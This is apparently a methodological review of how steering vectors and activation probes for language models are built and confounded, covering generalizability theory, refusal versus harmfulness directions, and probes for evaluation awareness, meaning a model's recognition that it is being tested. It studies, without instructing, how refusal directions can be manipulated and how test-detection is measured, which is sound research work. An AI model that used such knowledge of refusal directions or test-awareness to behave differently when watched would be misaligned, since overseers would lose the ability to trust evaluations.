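Treating stimuli as a sample can make an estimate much less certain. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and three geometric shapes. The amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes, and the estimated difference was 26 times its standard error when the analysis treated the stimuli as fixed, but 2.8 times when it treated them as a sample. For angry against fearful faces, the ratio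 fell from 3.3 to 0.7, too low to support any difference. The ratios fell because the standard errors grew, while the estimates hardly changed. Treating the stimuli as a sample mattered much less when there were many of them. In an arithmetic task with more than 7,000 problems, the average ratio across brain regions fell by 4%, compared with 45% in a language task that gave nearly everyone the same six stimuli.

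Contrast prompts invite the same mistake when a researcher counts activation differences. The 500 differences that Robertson and colleagues averaged for each concept, for example, came from only 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions. If $k$ pairs and $n$ questions are both samples, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{combination}}}{kn}.$$

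Treating the shares of variation in their grid as rough variances (16 for the pair, 42 each for the question and the combination) gives the average difference a variance of about 16/5 + 42/100 + 42/500 = 3.7. Treating all 500 differences as independent would give 100/500 = 0.2, about 18 times too small. The pairs contribute 86% of the variance because there are only five of them. Adding 100 questions would lower the total to about 3.5, while adding five pairs would lower it to about 2.1. The 3.7 estimate covers only the variation among pairs that GPT-5 would write from the same definition.

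Replications that reuse the same stimuli can repeat the fallacy. Social psychologists published many studies of the "risky shift", a tendency of groups to make riskier choices than individuals. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of these studies used the same set of stimuli, which later proved highly unrepresentative. A steering result that holds in ten models with one shared prompt set has a similar weakness.

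### When the stimulus is the confound

Clark's argument is about how far a finding generalizes. Wells and Windschitl add that a poor sample of stimuli can also make the finding itself wrong. Suppose one man and one woman ask strangers for directions, and the strangers help the man more. The cause could be gender or any other difference between the two people. Wells and Windschitl put the functional sample size at one, however many strangers take part.

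They described such a study, with 1,020 strangers, to students and teachers of psychology. When the description mentioned only "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied noticed the problem. When it named the accomplices as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Similarly, calling a vector "the average difference over five prompt pairs that GPT-5 wrote" makes the limited sample easier to see than calling it "the hedging vector".

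Research on child witnesses had this problem. Some studies found that mock jurors trusted children less than adults, and others found the reverse, but each had filmed only one or two witnesses of each age reading a script. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen child had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

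Choosing one stimulus per category can reverse a real difference. If adults are more credible than children on average but the two groups' credibility distributions overlap by half, a random child will be more credible than a random adult about 11% of the time. If a study used such a pair, recruiting more jurors would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Similarly, a large steering effect is poor evidence that a vector captured the concept it is named after, because an unusual pair of prompts can also produce a large effect.

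Wells and Windschitl exempt stimuli that appear in every condition. In a typical contrast prompt, this exemption covers the question but not the framing, which is the wording that places the question on the positive or negative side. In the persona recipe, each question appears on both sides, so its subject matter can't be confounded with the side. Each framing appears on only one side, so its length, tone and genre are confounded with the concept unless other framings vary them. Adding questions helps a vector cover the topics that come up in deployment, but separating the concept from the features of a particular wording requires more framings.

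### Generalizability theory

How many framings a researcher needs depends on how much the framings vary. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed a method for such questions, called generalizability theory, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). In an essay examination, for example, a student's mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner. The student is the object of measurement. The question and the examiner are facets, which are conditions that could have been different without changing what the examination is for. Generalizability theory divides the variance of the marks into components, one for each of these and one for each combination. Some examiners are strict with everybody, for instance, while others are strict only with students who write in a certain style.

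Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and found that the choice of model accounted for very little of the variance in the scores. Here the model is the object of measurement, and the facets are the framings used to build the probe and the items used to score it. With $k$ framings and $n$ items, the generalizability coefficient is

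$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mf}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{r}/(kn)}.$$

The coefficient's numerator is the real variance between models. The denominator adds to this the variance from framings that favour some models over others, the variance from items that do the same, and a remainder. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the squared correlation between the observed scores and those the researcher would get by averaging over every admissible framing and item.

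Take variances of 4 for models, 12 for models combined with framings, 1 for models combined with items and 3 for the remainder:

| Framings | Items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.77 |

With one framing, the coefficient cannot exceed 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, however many items are used. With 12 framings and unlimited items, it would reach 0.80, a conventional threshold. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* finds a corresponding limit in psychology. When all participants see the same stimuli, adding participants cannot raise the chance of detecting an effect above a certain level.

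The formula leaves out the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that effect does not change the models' ranking. But a researcher who wants to report how aware a particular model is needs to account for it with a second coefficient, $\Phi$, whose denominator also contains the variance between framings and between items.

Similar reasoning predicts how closely two steering vectors will agree. Suppose the vector from any one framing is the sum of a part $c$ that all framings share and a part peculiar to the framing, with average squared length $s^2$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated peculiar parts are nearly at right angles. Two vectors, each averaged over its own $k$ framings, will then have a cosine of about

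$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + s^2/k}.$$

If $s^2$ is twice $\|c\|^2$, the expected cosine is 0.33 with one framing each and 0.80 with eight. But $c$ also contains any confound that all the framings share, so a high cosine does not rule out such a confound.

### Parallels in social science

Political scientists often run experiments in which they change one detail of a description and measure how readers respond. A researcher does something similar with a pair of contrast prompts.

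Readers may infer more from a detail than the researcher intended. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied vignettes (short descriptions of invented situations) that differ in whether they call a foreign country a democracy. The label also changes where readers think the country is, so the researcher learns the combined effect of the label and everything readers infer from it. The researcher can isolate the effect of democracy only if the versions are information equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same beliefs about all other background facts. Urging readers to think abstractly did not help. Stating a background fact in both versions balanced beliefs about that fact and closely related ones, but not about others.

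A language model can draw similar inferences from a framing. "You are an evil assistant" may shift its activations toward fiction, melodrama or a user who enjoys villains, even though the prompt mentions none of them. Matching two prompts for length, syntax and vocabulary balances those features of the text, but does not control for what the model computes from it. In the notation of the previous section, some features $z_j$ exist only in the model's processing, so inspecting the prompts will not reveal them.

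Texts also have features that nobody has measured. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, consider experiments that show people randomly chosen texts to learn the effect of one property, such as an attack on a political opponent. Random assignment makes the readers of different texts comparable, but the texts can still differ in other ways. If attacks also tend to be angrier or more specific, those properties confound the estimate. Fong and Grimmer recommend adjusting for such features where researchers can measure them and using many versions of each text. Similarly, randomly assigning questions to framings balances the questions but doesn't remove other differences between the framings.

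Conjoint experiments remove this imbalance by design, but the choice of sample still matters. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. Researchers usually report the effect of one attribute, averaged over all the others. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that this average depends on how common each value of the other attributes is. Most researchers make every value equally likely, although real candidates' attributes are far from evenly distributed. Suppose legal experience gains a candidate 10 points among voters if she is a newcomer and 2 if she already holds office. The average effect is 6 points if half the profiles are newcomers, but 3.6 if only a fifth are.

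The concept term $\bar d$ in a steering vector is the same kind of average, taken over the prompts' topics instead of the candidates' other attributes. Weighting every question equally, as the persona recipe does, amounts to assuming that users will raise those topics equally often. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai instead average over the distribution the claim is about, either by building it into the design or by reweighting afterwards. Researchers have begun to try importance weighting on steering vectors too.

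### Four dimensions of external validity

An effect can fail to carry over for reasons other than the mix of topics. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) distinguish a study's units, treatments, outcomes and contexts, any of which may differ from those of the target population.

| Dimension | Survey experiment | Steering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The people who take part | The mix of prompts to which the researcher applies the vector |
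| Treatments | The version of the text that people read | The vector, as produced by particular contrast prompts, at a particular layer and strength |
| Outcomes | The question that measures the response | The outcome measure: answer probabilities, ratings of free text or actions in a task |
| Contexts | Country, period and setting | The model, its system prompt, and whether it is chatting or working as an agent |

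If the claim is about language models in general, the models are also units, and a study of three models has a sample of three. Held-out questions from the dataset used to build the vector are new units from the same sampling frame, with the same outcome and usually the same context. A vector can succeed on these questions and still fail on all four dimensions.

The results for sycophancy in Llama 2 were mixed when both the model and the outcome measure changed. The risk-taking vectors worked on questionnaires but failed on gambling, where only the outcome measure changed.

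The share of variance explained by the choice of prompt can also depend heavily on the outcome measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 10 differently worded prompts 100 times each on 12 models, without steering. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas, but only 4% of the variance in their number. Haase and colleagues cite the fixed-effect fallacy as a reason to repeat each prompt. However, all ten prompts asked for uses of a plastic bottle, so the percentages may not hold for other objects.

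Egami and Hartman also distinguish between generalising the size of an effect and generalising only its sign, which is easier. A researcher who wants to know whether a vector generally reduces hedging can test it on deliberately varied prompts, models and measures and see whether the effect keeps the same sign. A developer who needs hedging to fall below a set rate has to know the size of the effect on the deployment distribution.

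### Where the analogy fails

Noise is seldom the main obstacle in building a steering vector, because prompts are easier to collect than survey responses. A language model can write a thousand more prompts in minutes, and a researcher can run every combination of question and framing from a fresh start. Survey respondents are expensive, and a person who has read one version of a vignette will remember it when reading the next. But additional prompts from the same source share its gaps, so they help mostly when the researcher varies the authors, formats and framings.

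Nobody has a list of all possible prompts to sample from, as a survey of voters can sample from the electoral register. Logs of real conversations are the closest substitute, but they are often private, they describe past users, and they don't exist for a product that has not launched. The questions in a contrast set can resemble those asked in deployment, but framings such as "You are an evil assistant" are written to produce a contrast. Customers hardly ever use them, so they have no natural frequency to match. Wells and Windschitl concede that even in psychology it is often impossible to define the population of stimuli. As partial substitutes, they accept a reasoned argument that the chosen stimuli are typical, or matching on relevant features. A variance component for framings therefore describes the set of framings that someone chose to write, and it would be larger for a more eccentric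 set.

A survey average is judged by how close it is to the true value. A steering vector is also an estimate, but it is then added to a model's activations, and an accurate estimate may not steer well. A vector from a perfectly representative sample may steer badly if it averages over topics that need different shifts, while a biased vector may steer well if its error has little effect on later layers. Weighting prompts to match deployment makes the vector a better estimate of the average shift, but researchers have to steer the model and measure its output to find out whether its behaviour also improves.

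## Experiments that add or remove a confound

A researcher who knows which feature is the confound can measure its effect on steering. She can deliberately unbalance the contrast prompts on that feature and compare the resulting vector with one from balanced prompts. She can also look for cases in which one of two features that normally occur together appears without the other.

### A planted topic

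In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues introduced a topic imbalance into the prompts for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include fishing, dog training and islands. They clustered the instructions' activations into five topic groups and made two prompt sets of equal size. The balanced set kept the topics' natural proportions, while about 90% of the skewed set came from one group. They computed vectors from each set by grand-mean centring, a variant of the difference of means that subtracts the average over all the concepts from the average for the intended one.

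To score a steered response, a language model rates it from 0 to 2 on how fully it includes the concept ($a$), how closely it relates to the user's instruction ($b$) and how fluent it is ($c$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

and it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a fluent and relevant response that omits the concept scores 0. In the paper's main experiments, three unsteered models averaged 0.15 to 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt gave 0.97 to 1.05. Xenos and colleagues also had 23 people rate 296 responses from those experiments. The people ranked five methods in the same order as the language model did, although the two agreed only moderately on individual responses and hardly at all on fluency.

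The skewed prompts lowered the average score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. If the ten concepts would have scored about 0.16 without steering, the imbalance removed nearly two-thirds of the gain from steering. The cosine similarity between the skewed vector and the topic direction reached 0.849. A unit vector with that similarity has a component of 0.85 along the topic and only 0.53 along all other directions combined, including the concept's.

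Because Xenos and colleagues knew the topic direction $u$, they could delete it from the skewed vector:

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u.$$

This raised the score to 0.583 and separated two possible explanations for the lower score. The skewed prompts added a topic to the vector, but they also covered fewer topics, which alone could have weakened it. The corrected vector came from the same narrow prompts and steered as well as the balanced one, so the added topic accounts for essentially all of the loss. The researchers' own projection method, which does not require knowing the topic, reached 0.543.

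The results for ten concepts show that a topic imbalance can seriously impair steering, but they are too few to predict the effect on another concept. The main text gives averages without their spread, so the loss might have been similar for every concept or concentrated in a few. The combined score also doesn't show whether the responses expressed the concept less, followed the instruction less closely or became less fluent.

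The design also favoured a large effect. An imbalance of 90% is severe, and clustering by activation finds groups of prompts that the model represents very differently, so both the imbalance $p_j^+ - p_j^-$ and the shift $u_j$ were large.

### Age and gender in generated images

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) steered image generators by adding a vector to the encoded text prompt. A language model wrote the contrast prompts used to compute the vector. When the prompts for age paired descriptions such as "a young woman" with "a old man", the resulting vector changed the person's apparent gender as well as their age. If every pair has this form, age and gender always change together, so the vector contains the full shift for both.

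Ekin and Gandelsman corrected the vector by making two changes. They asked for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and they averaged the activations for only the words "young" and "old" instead of the whole description. The corrected vector changed age with much less effect on gender. Either change alone might have been enough. In an encoder that processes text from left to right, the activation at "old" cannot depend on the word "man" that follows it, so reading only that token would exclude gender even with the original prompts. The evidence is also limited to example images, and they did not measure how much the vector changed gender before and after the correction.

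### Two concepts called refusal

Anyone who reads the prompts in the age example can see the problem. Researchers took longer to examine a similar problem in the refusal direction, one of the most widely used directions in this field. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that adding one direction to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

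A chat model normally refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. The two sides therefore differ in what the user is asking for and in what the model is about to do. Suppose harmfulness shifts the activation by $u_H$ and an upcoming refusal shifts it by $u_R$. If the model refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, the difference of means is

$$u_H + 0.96\,u_R.$$

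Researchers have called this mixture both a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* subtracts the average activation over 450 harmless requests from the average over 450 harmful ones and calls the result the refusal direction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) does the same kind of subtraction with requests in several languages and calls the result the harmfulness direction.

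Separating the two concepts requires the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. If the shifts simply add, different comparisons isolate different concepts:

| Comparison | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus accepted harmless | Harmfulness and refusal |
| Refused harmless minus accepted harmless | Refusal |
| Accepted harmful minus accepted harmless | Harmfulness |

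Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected all four kinds of request. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers the chat format adds. At each point, they located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to.

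At the end of the instruction, the exceptions were mostly closer to requests that matched them in harmfulness. For example, a harmful request that the model accepted was closer to the other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the same request was closer to the accepted ones. So the model seems to represent harmfulness at the end of the instruction and its upcoming response at the end of the prompt.

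Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Steering with either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that took the instruction to be harmful should answer "Certainly", while a push toward the language of refusal should favour "No".

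With a harmless instruction, the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

The test gives better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, so a vector with no influence on the answer would produce the same result as one that promotes refusal. In an online discussion, a commenter also objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name for the direction, which makes the model more likely to produce certain words. Depending on the context, those words may express a refusal or just a negative answer.

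### Follow-up tests across model families

By mid-2026, some researchers were treating the separation between harmfulness and refusal as established, and the safety training method *HARC* (2026) assumes it. Tests on other models support a distinction between the two, but they also show how much the measured separation depends on the choice of prompts and tokens.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from eleven kinds of request, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?" In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from separate samples of the same kind of request had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so noise does not explain the differences. Ten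 of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences among those ten came from the requests contrasted with that pool.

Those requests differ in topic and in the reason for refusing, and the vector can capture both. Adding any of the eleven directions at the chosen strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of requests, harmful and harmless alike, but the reasons it gave depended on the direction. In a test on 25 harmful requests, every refusal cited the model's own limitations after steering with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person. With the direction from requests on inappropriate topics, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The difference was less clear in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason for both directions.

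Joad and colleagues also held harmfulness fixed by comparing harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the usual one, which comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, the similarity should have been close to 1.

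The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Under the simple additive account, with harmfulness and refusal at right angles, a cosine of 0.08 would mean that harmfulness shifts the activation about twelve times as far as refusal does. That would be surprising just before the response, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations clustered by refusal. It is more likely that the refused harmless requests are unusual in other ways, which would confound this comparison too. Models tend to refuse a harmless request because something in it sounds dangerous.

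The token position from which a direction is taken also matters. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the prompt. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977 after rescaling each dimension. In that second comparison, the two contrasts contained largely the same requests because the model refused most of the harmful ones, and Reblitz-Richardson regards the agreement as close to a tautology. The cosine of 0.16 therefore partly reflects the difference in token position.

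Reading the activation at the end of the instruction introduces another confound, because that activation also reflects which word or punctuation mark is there. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token accounted for the readings of a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 runs.

Even a same-token comparison needs a suitable baseline for judging whether a cosine is low. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions for refusal and moral judgement (whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of an action) at the final token of the prompt. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. But activations at the final token vary mainly along 8 to 15 dimensions, and random directions that follow the same pattern of variation can reach cosines of 0.4 to 0.5, compared with the few hundredths typical of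 the full activation space. None of the three values is therefore evidence that refusal and moral judgement are related, though the test could also miss a modest relation.

#### A result that failed its control

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the steering test with the appended question about harm and at first found an effect in two model families. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B.

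Such reversals can come from general disturbance, which a random vector of the same length would also cause. When Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama with vectors of matched length and a random control, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly toward "safe". The remaining evidence for the causal claim comes from Qwen, where two-thirds of the answers also did not change.

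*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a direction that passes such a control. In eight models, adding each model's own refusal-related direction to ordinary prompts raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, while random directions of the same length raised it by at most 0.02. The researchers then lengthened the random directions by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, so that they disturbed the model's predictions on harmless text as much as the refusal-related direction did. The random directions still had less effect on refusal, though the margin was narrow in the weakest case.

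Comparing a steering vector with a random direction rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but it cannot detect a confound. A random direction represents neither harmfulness nor refusal, so a vector that mixes the two will outperform it, just as a vector for only one of them would. Telling the two concepts apart requires an outcome they affect differently, such as the answer to the question about harm.

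#### What refusal depends on in different models

Reblitz-Richardson also investigated which information moves a model toward refusal, using pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of one request's activation with the corresponding part of the other's, then measured how far the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement moved. Replacing only certain directions shows how much of the full effect comes from those directions.

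In OLMo-3, sixteen directions that distinguish moral from neutral text accounted for 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harmfulness direction accounted for 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that refusal responds to a fairly narrow signal of harm, although with 42 pairs the uncertainty interval for the main comparison between refusal and judgement includes zero.

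In Llama 3.1, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while harmfulness alone accounted for 59% of the effect on refusal. The result for Qwen fell between the two and was inconclusive, and GPT-OSS was not given this test. A refusal vector may therefore also capture different neighbouring concepts in different models, even when the contrast prompts are identical.

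### From planted confounds to natural ones

Researchers choose the size of a confound they plant. In the topic experiment, the topic's component in the skewed vector was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. If an ordinary prompt set had a quarter of that imbalance and the rest of the vector stayed the same, the cosine with the topic direction would fall from 0.85 to about 0.37. The experiment shows what happens near the severe end of the range of possible imbalances, but it does not estimate where an ordinary set would fall in that range.

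In the paper's results, the balanced prompts, which kept their natural topic proportions, scored almost as well as the skewed prompts did after the topic direction was removed. This is weak evidence, but natural imbalance along that direction probably lowered scores only slightly for these ten concepts. Other directions could still have contained confounds that neither prompt set was designed to reveal.

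An exploratory report suggests that harmful and harmless requests naturally differ considerably in ways other than harm. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace built directions from harmful prompts in one public dataset and harmless instructions in another, Alpaca, at 39 stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. Near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned what harm is, the directions already ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 90% of the time. The prompts must have differed in simpler ways, such as their vocabulary. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the figure fell to between 60% and 80%, where 50% would be chance. Some of the remaining above-chance performance may come from sentence structure, which the rewording largely preserved.

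Alpaca also supplied the harmless prompts for the refusal direction in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, so similar differences may be present there. But Maruyama and Pace's early figures measure how easily simple features distinguish two datasets, not how much of a fully trained model's steering vector those features make up or how much they change its output. By the end of training, the directions also ranked the rewritten prompts well, which suggests that they had come to capture more than vocabulary. Estimating the natural confound's share of the vector would require changing the suspected feature in the original contrast prompts while keeping the concept, then measuring how far the vector moves.

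## Experiments that change the wording and keep the concept

Noël changed only the wording around a fixed set of tasks and measured how far the resulting direction for evaluation awareness moved. Researchers build a probe for this concept from prompts that present a task as a test and prompts that present it as ordinary use, then check how well the direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. A task can be presented as a test in many ways, and the method includes no rule for choosing one.

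### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël wrote six evaluation framings, including a benchmark and a supervised trial, and six deployment framings, including a private chat and a customer support session. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 directions per model. The task text was identical in every prompt set, so any difference between the directions had to come from the framings.

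The deployment framings share a message but differ in many other ways. Three of them include an explicit statement that no one is grading the response. One describes a private chat with an ordinary person, another describes an agent partway through a job for a waiting user, and the third describes an application that sends the model automated requests. A direction built with the agent framing can therefore also contain whatever the model computes about long, multi-step jobs.

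To check for noise, Noël built directions from separate halves of the tasks. Across ten models, two directions from the same pair of framings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. A single task was enough to reproduce a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99, because the task text cancels when the activations are subtracted, leaving almost entirely what the framings contribute. Noël averaged activations over the whole prompt, including the words of the framing, but using only the last token gave a similar cosine of 0.35 between different pairs.

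The figure of 0.37 probably overstates how closely two independent researchers' directions would agree, because some of the compared directions share a framing. Noël attributed 27% of the variation in direction to a part common to all 36 pairs, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If the directions have equal length, the expected cosine between two of them is the sum of the shares they have in common. This gives about 0.67 for two directions with the same evaluation framing, 0.59 for two with the same deployment framing, and 0.27 for two with no framing in common. The average over all possible comparisons is 0.37, as Noël found. Researchers who each wrote both framings themselves should therefore expect a cosine of about 0.27.

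Noël then scored each direction on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, labelled as testing or deployment. The score uses the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The main analysis used four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The following scores all come from the supervised-trial framing, combined with three different deployment framings:

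| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Requests from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested if they used the agent framing, but less aware if they used the private chat. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

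In earlier studies, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose with model size, and Manek (2026) found that they fell. Both correlations lie within Noël's range, so wording alone could account for the disagreement. But a range that wide would contain almost any correlation, and the two studies also used mostly different models.

With only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the three in the table does. When Noël split the 400 scoring prompts in half, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples. The trends are therefore fairly stable across scoring prompts for these four models, but other models of the same sizes might not follow them. In six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, the correlation was again positive or negative depending on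 the framings, although 67% of the values were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2.

### How much of a score reflects the model

In the main design, the choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The generalizability coefficient for a study with one pair of framings and one sample of items was 0.018, far below the usual threshold of 0.80. If we set the variance between models to 1, Noël's results imply a variance of about 47 for the interaction between models and framings. With a single pair of framings, even an unlimited number of items would therefore give only

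$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 47} \approx 0.021.$$

More framings would raise the coefficient much further, to a limit of 0.54. The remaining error comes from models responding differently to particular items.

The interaction is so large because the ranking of the models changes with the framing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has the highest score in the table with the private chat and the lowest with the agent framing. Agreement among the 36 pairs was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

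Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine pairs of framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured, no number of framings would give a coefficient of 0.80. Reusing framings in new combinations also helps less than it seems to, because the 36 pairs contain only 12 separate framings. Treating the pairs as independent gives the full design a coefficient of 0.63, but accounting for the shared framings lowers it to 0.26.

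Four models are too few to estimate the variance between models precisely. The model accounted for 3% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13% in OLMo-2, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.26 respectively. The exact figures evidently vary by model family, but a single pair of framings gave an unreliable comparison in all three families.

Undocumented details of the procedure mattered too. Noël tried 12 versions that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to average. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing the invisible line-ending characters in a file once reversed the sign of a main result.

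### Scoring well without the concept

The prompts used for scoring are also confounded, because the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a prompt and ignores their order, to tell the two kinds apart. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, 99.3% of the time. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated a user. A probe could therefore score well by detecting multiple-choice questions. The harmful and harmless requests common in refusal research were just as easy to tell apart by their words.

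To measure how directions score without the concept, Noël used 204 pairs of contrast prompts that Manek had released and chose at random which activation in each pair to subtract from the other. This keeps the questions, the model and the calculation the same but removes any consistent link to evaluation. Across four models and two prompt formats, these content-free directions scored on average 70% to 116% as much as the published directions. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free averages were 0.220 and 0.203.

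A meaningless direction scores this well for two reasons. The score counts separation regardless of which kind of prompt ranks higher and takes the best of dozens of layers, so chance always raises it. The two kinds of prompt also differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction separates them a little. Noël concludes that the scores are weak evidence of evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The rising trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported weakened only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56, after a correction for choosing the best layer, but Noël did not run the content-free test on their models.

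In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. To test for the format confound, she then had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

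A second probe, trained on both formats for each kind of prompt, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This result is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to recognise a particular dataset. All its conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and Devbunova tested it on other prompts from the same sources.

Researchers often match prompts carefully to prevent such problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's prompts also had identical tasks, but most of the direction still depended on the particular framings. The 16 pairs may partly avoid this problem if they describe many different situations.

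Noël designed the 12 framings, and a more uniform set would have produced less variation. The study also includes no steering experiments, and two directions with different probe scores may still have the same effect on what a model writes.

### Steering with seven types of prompt

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat with vectors built from different types of prompt. They used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour. The contrast could come from an answer at the end of the prompt that shows or lacks the behaviour, an instruction at the start to show or avoid it, or five worked examples. Using one, two or all three of these gave seven types of prompt. For each type and dataset, the researchers built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

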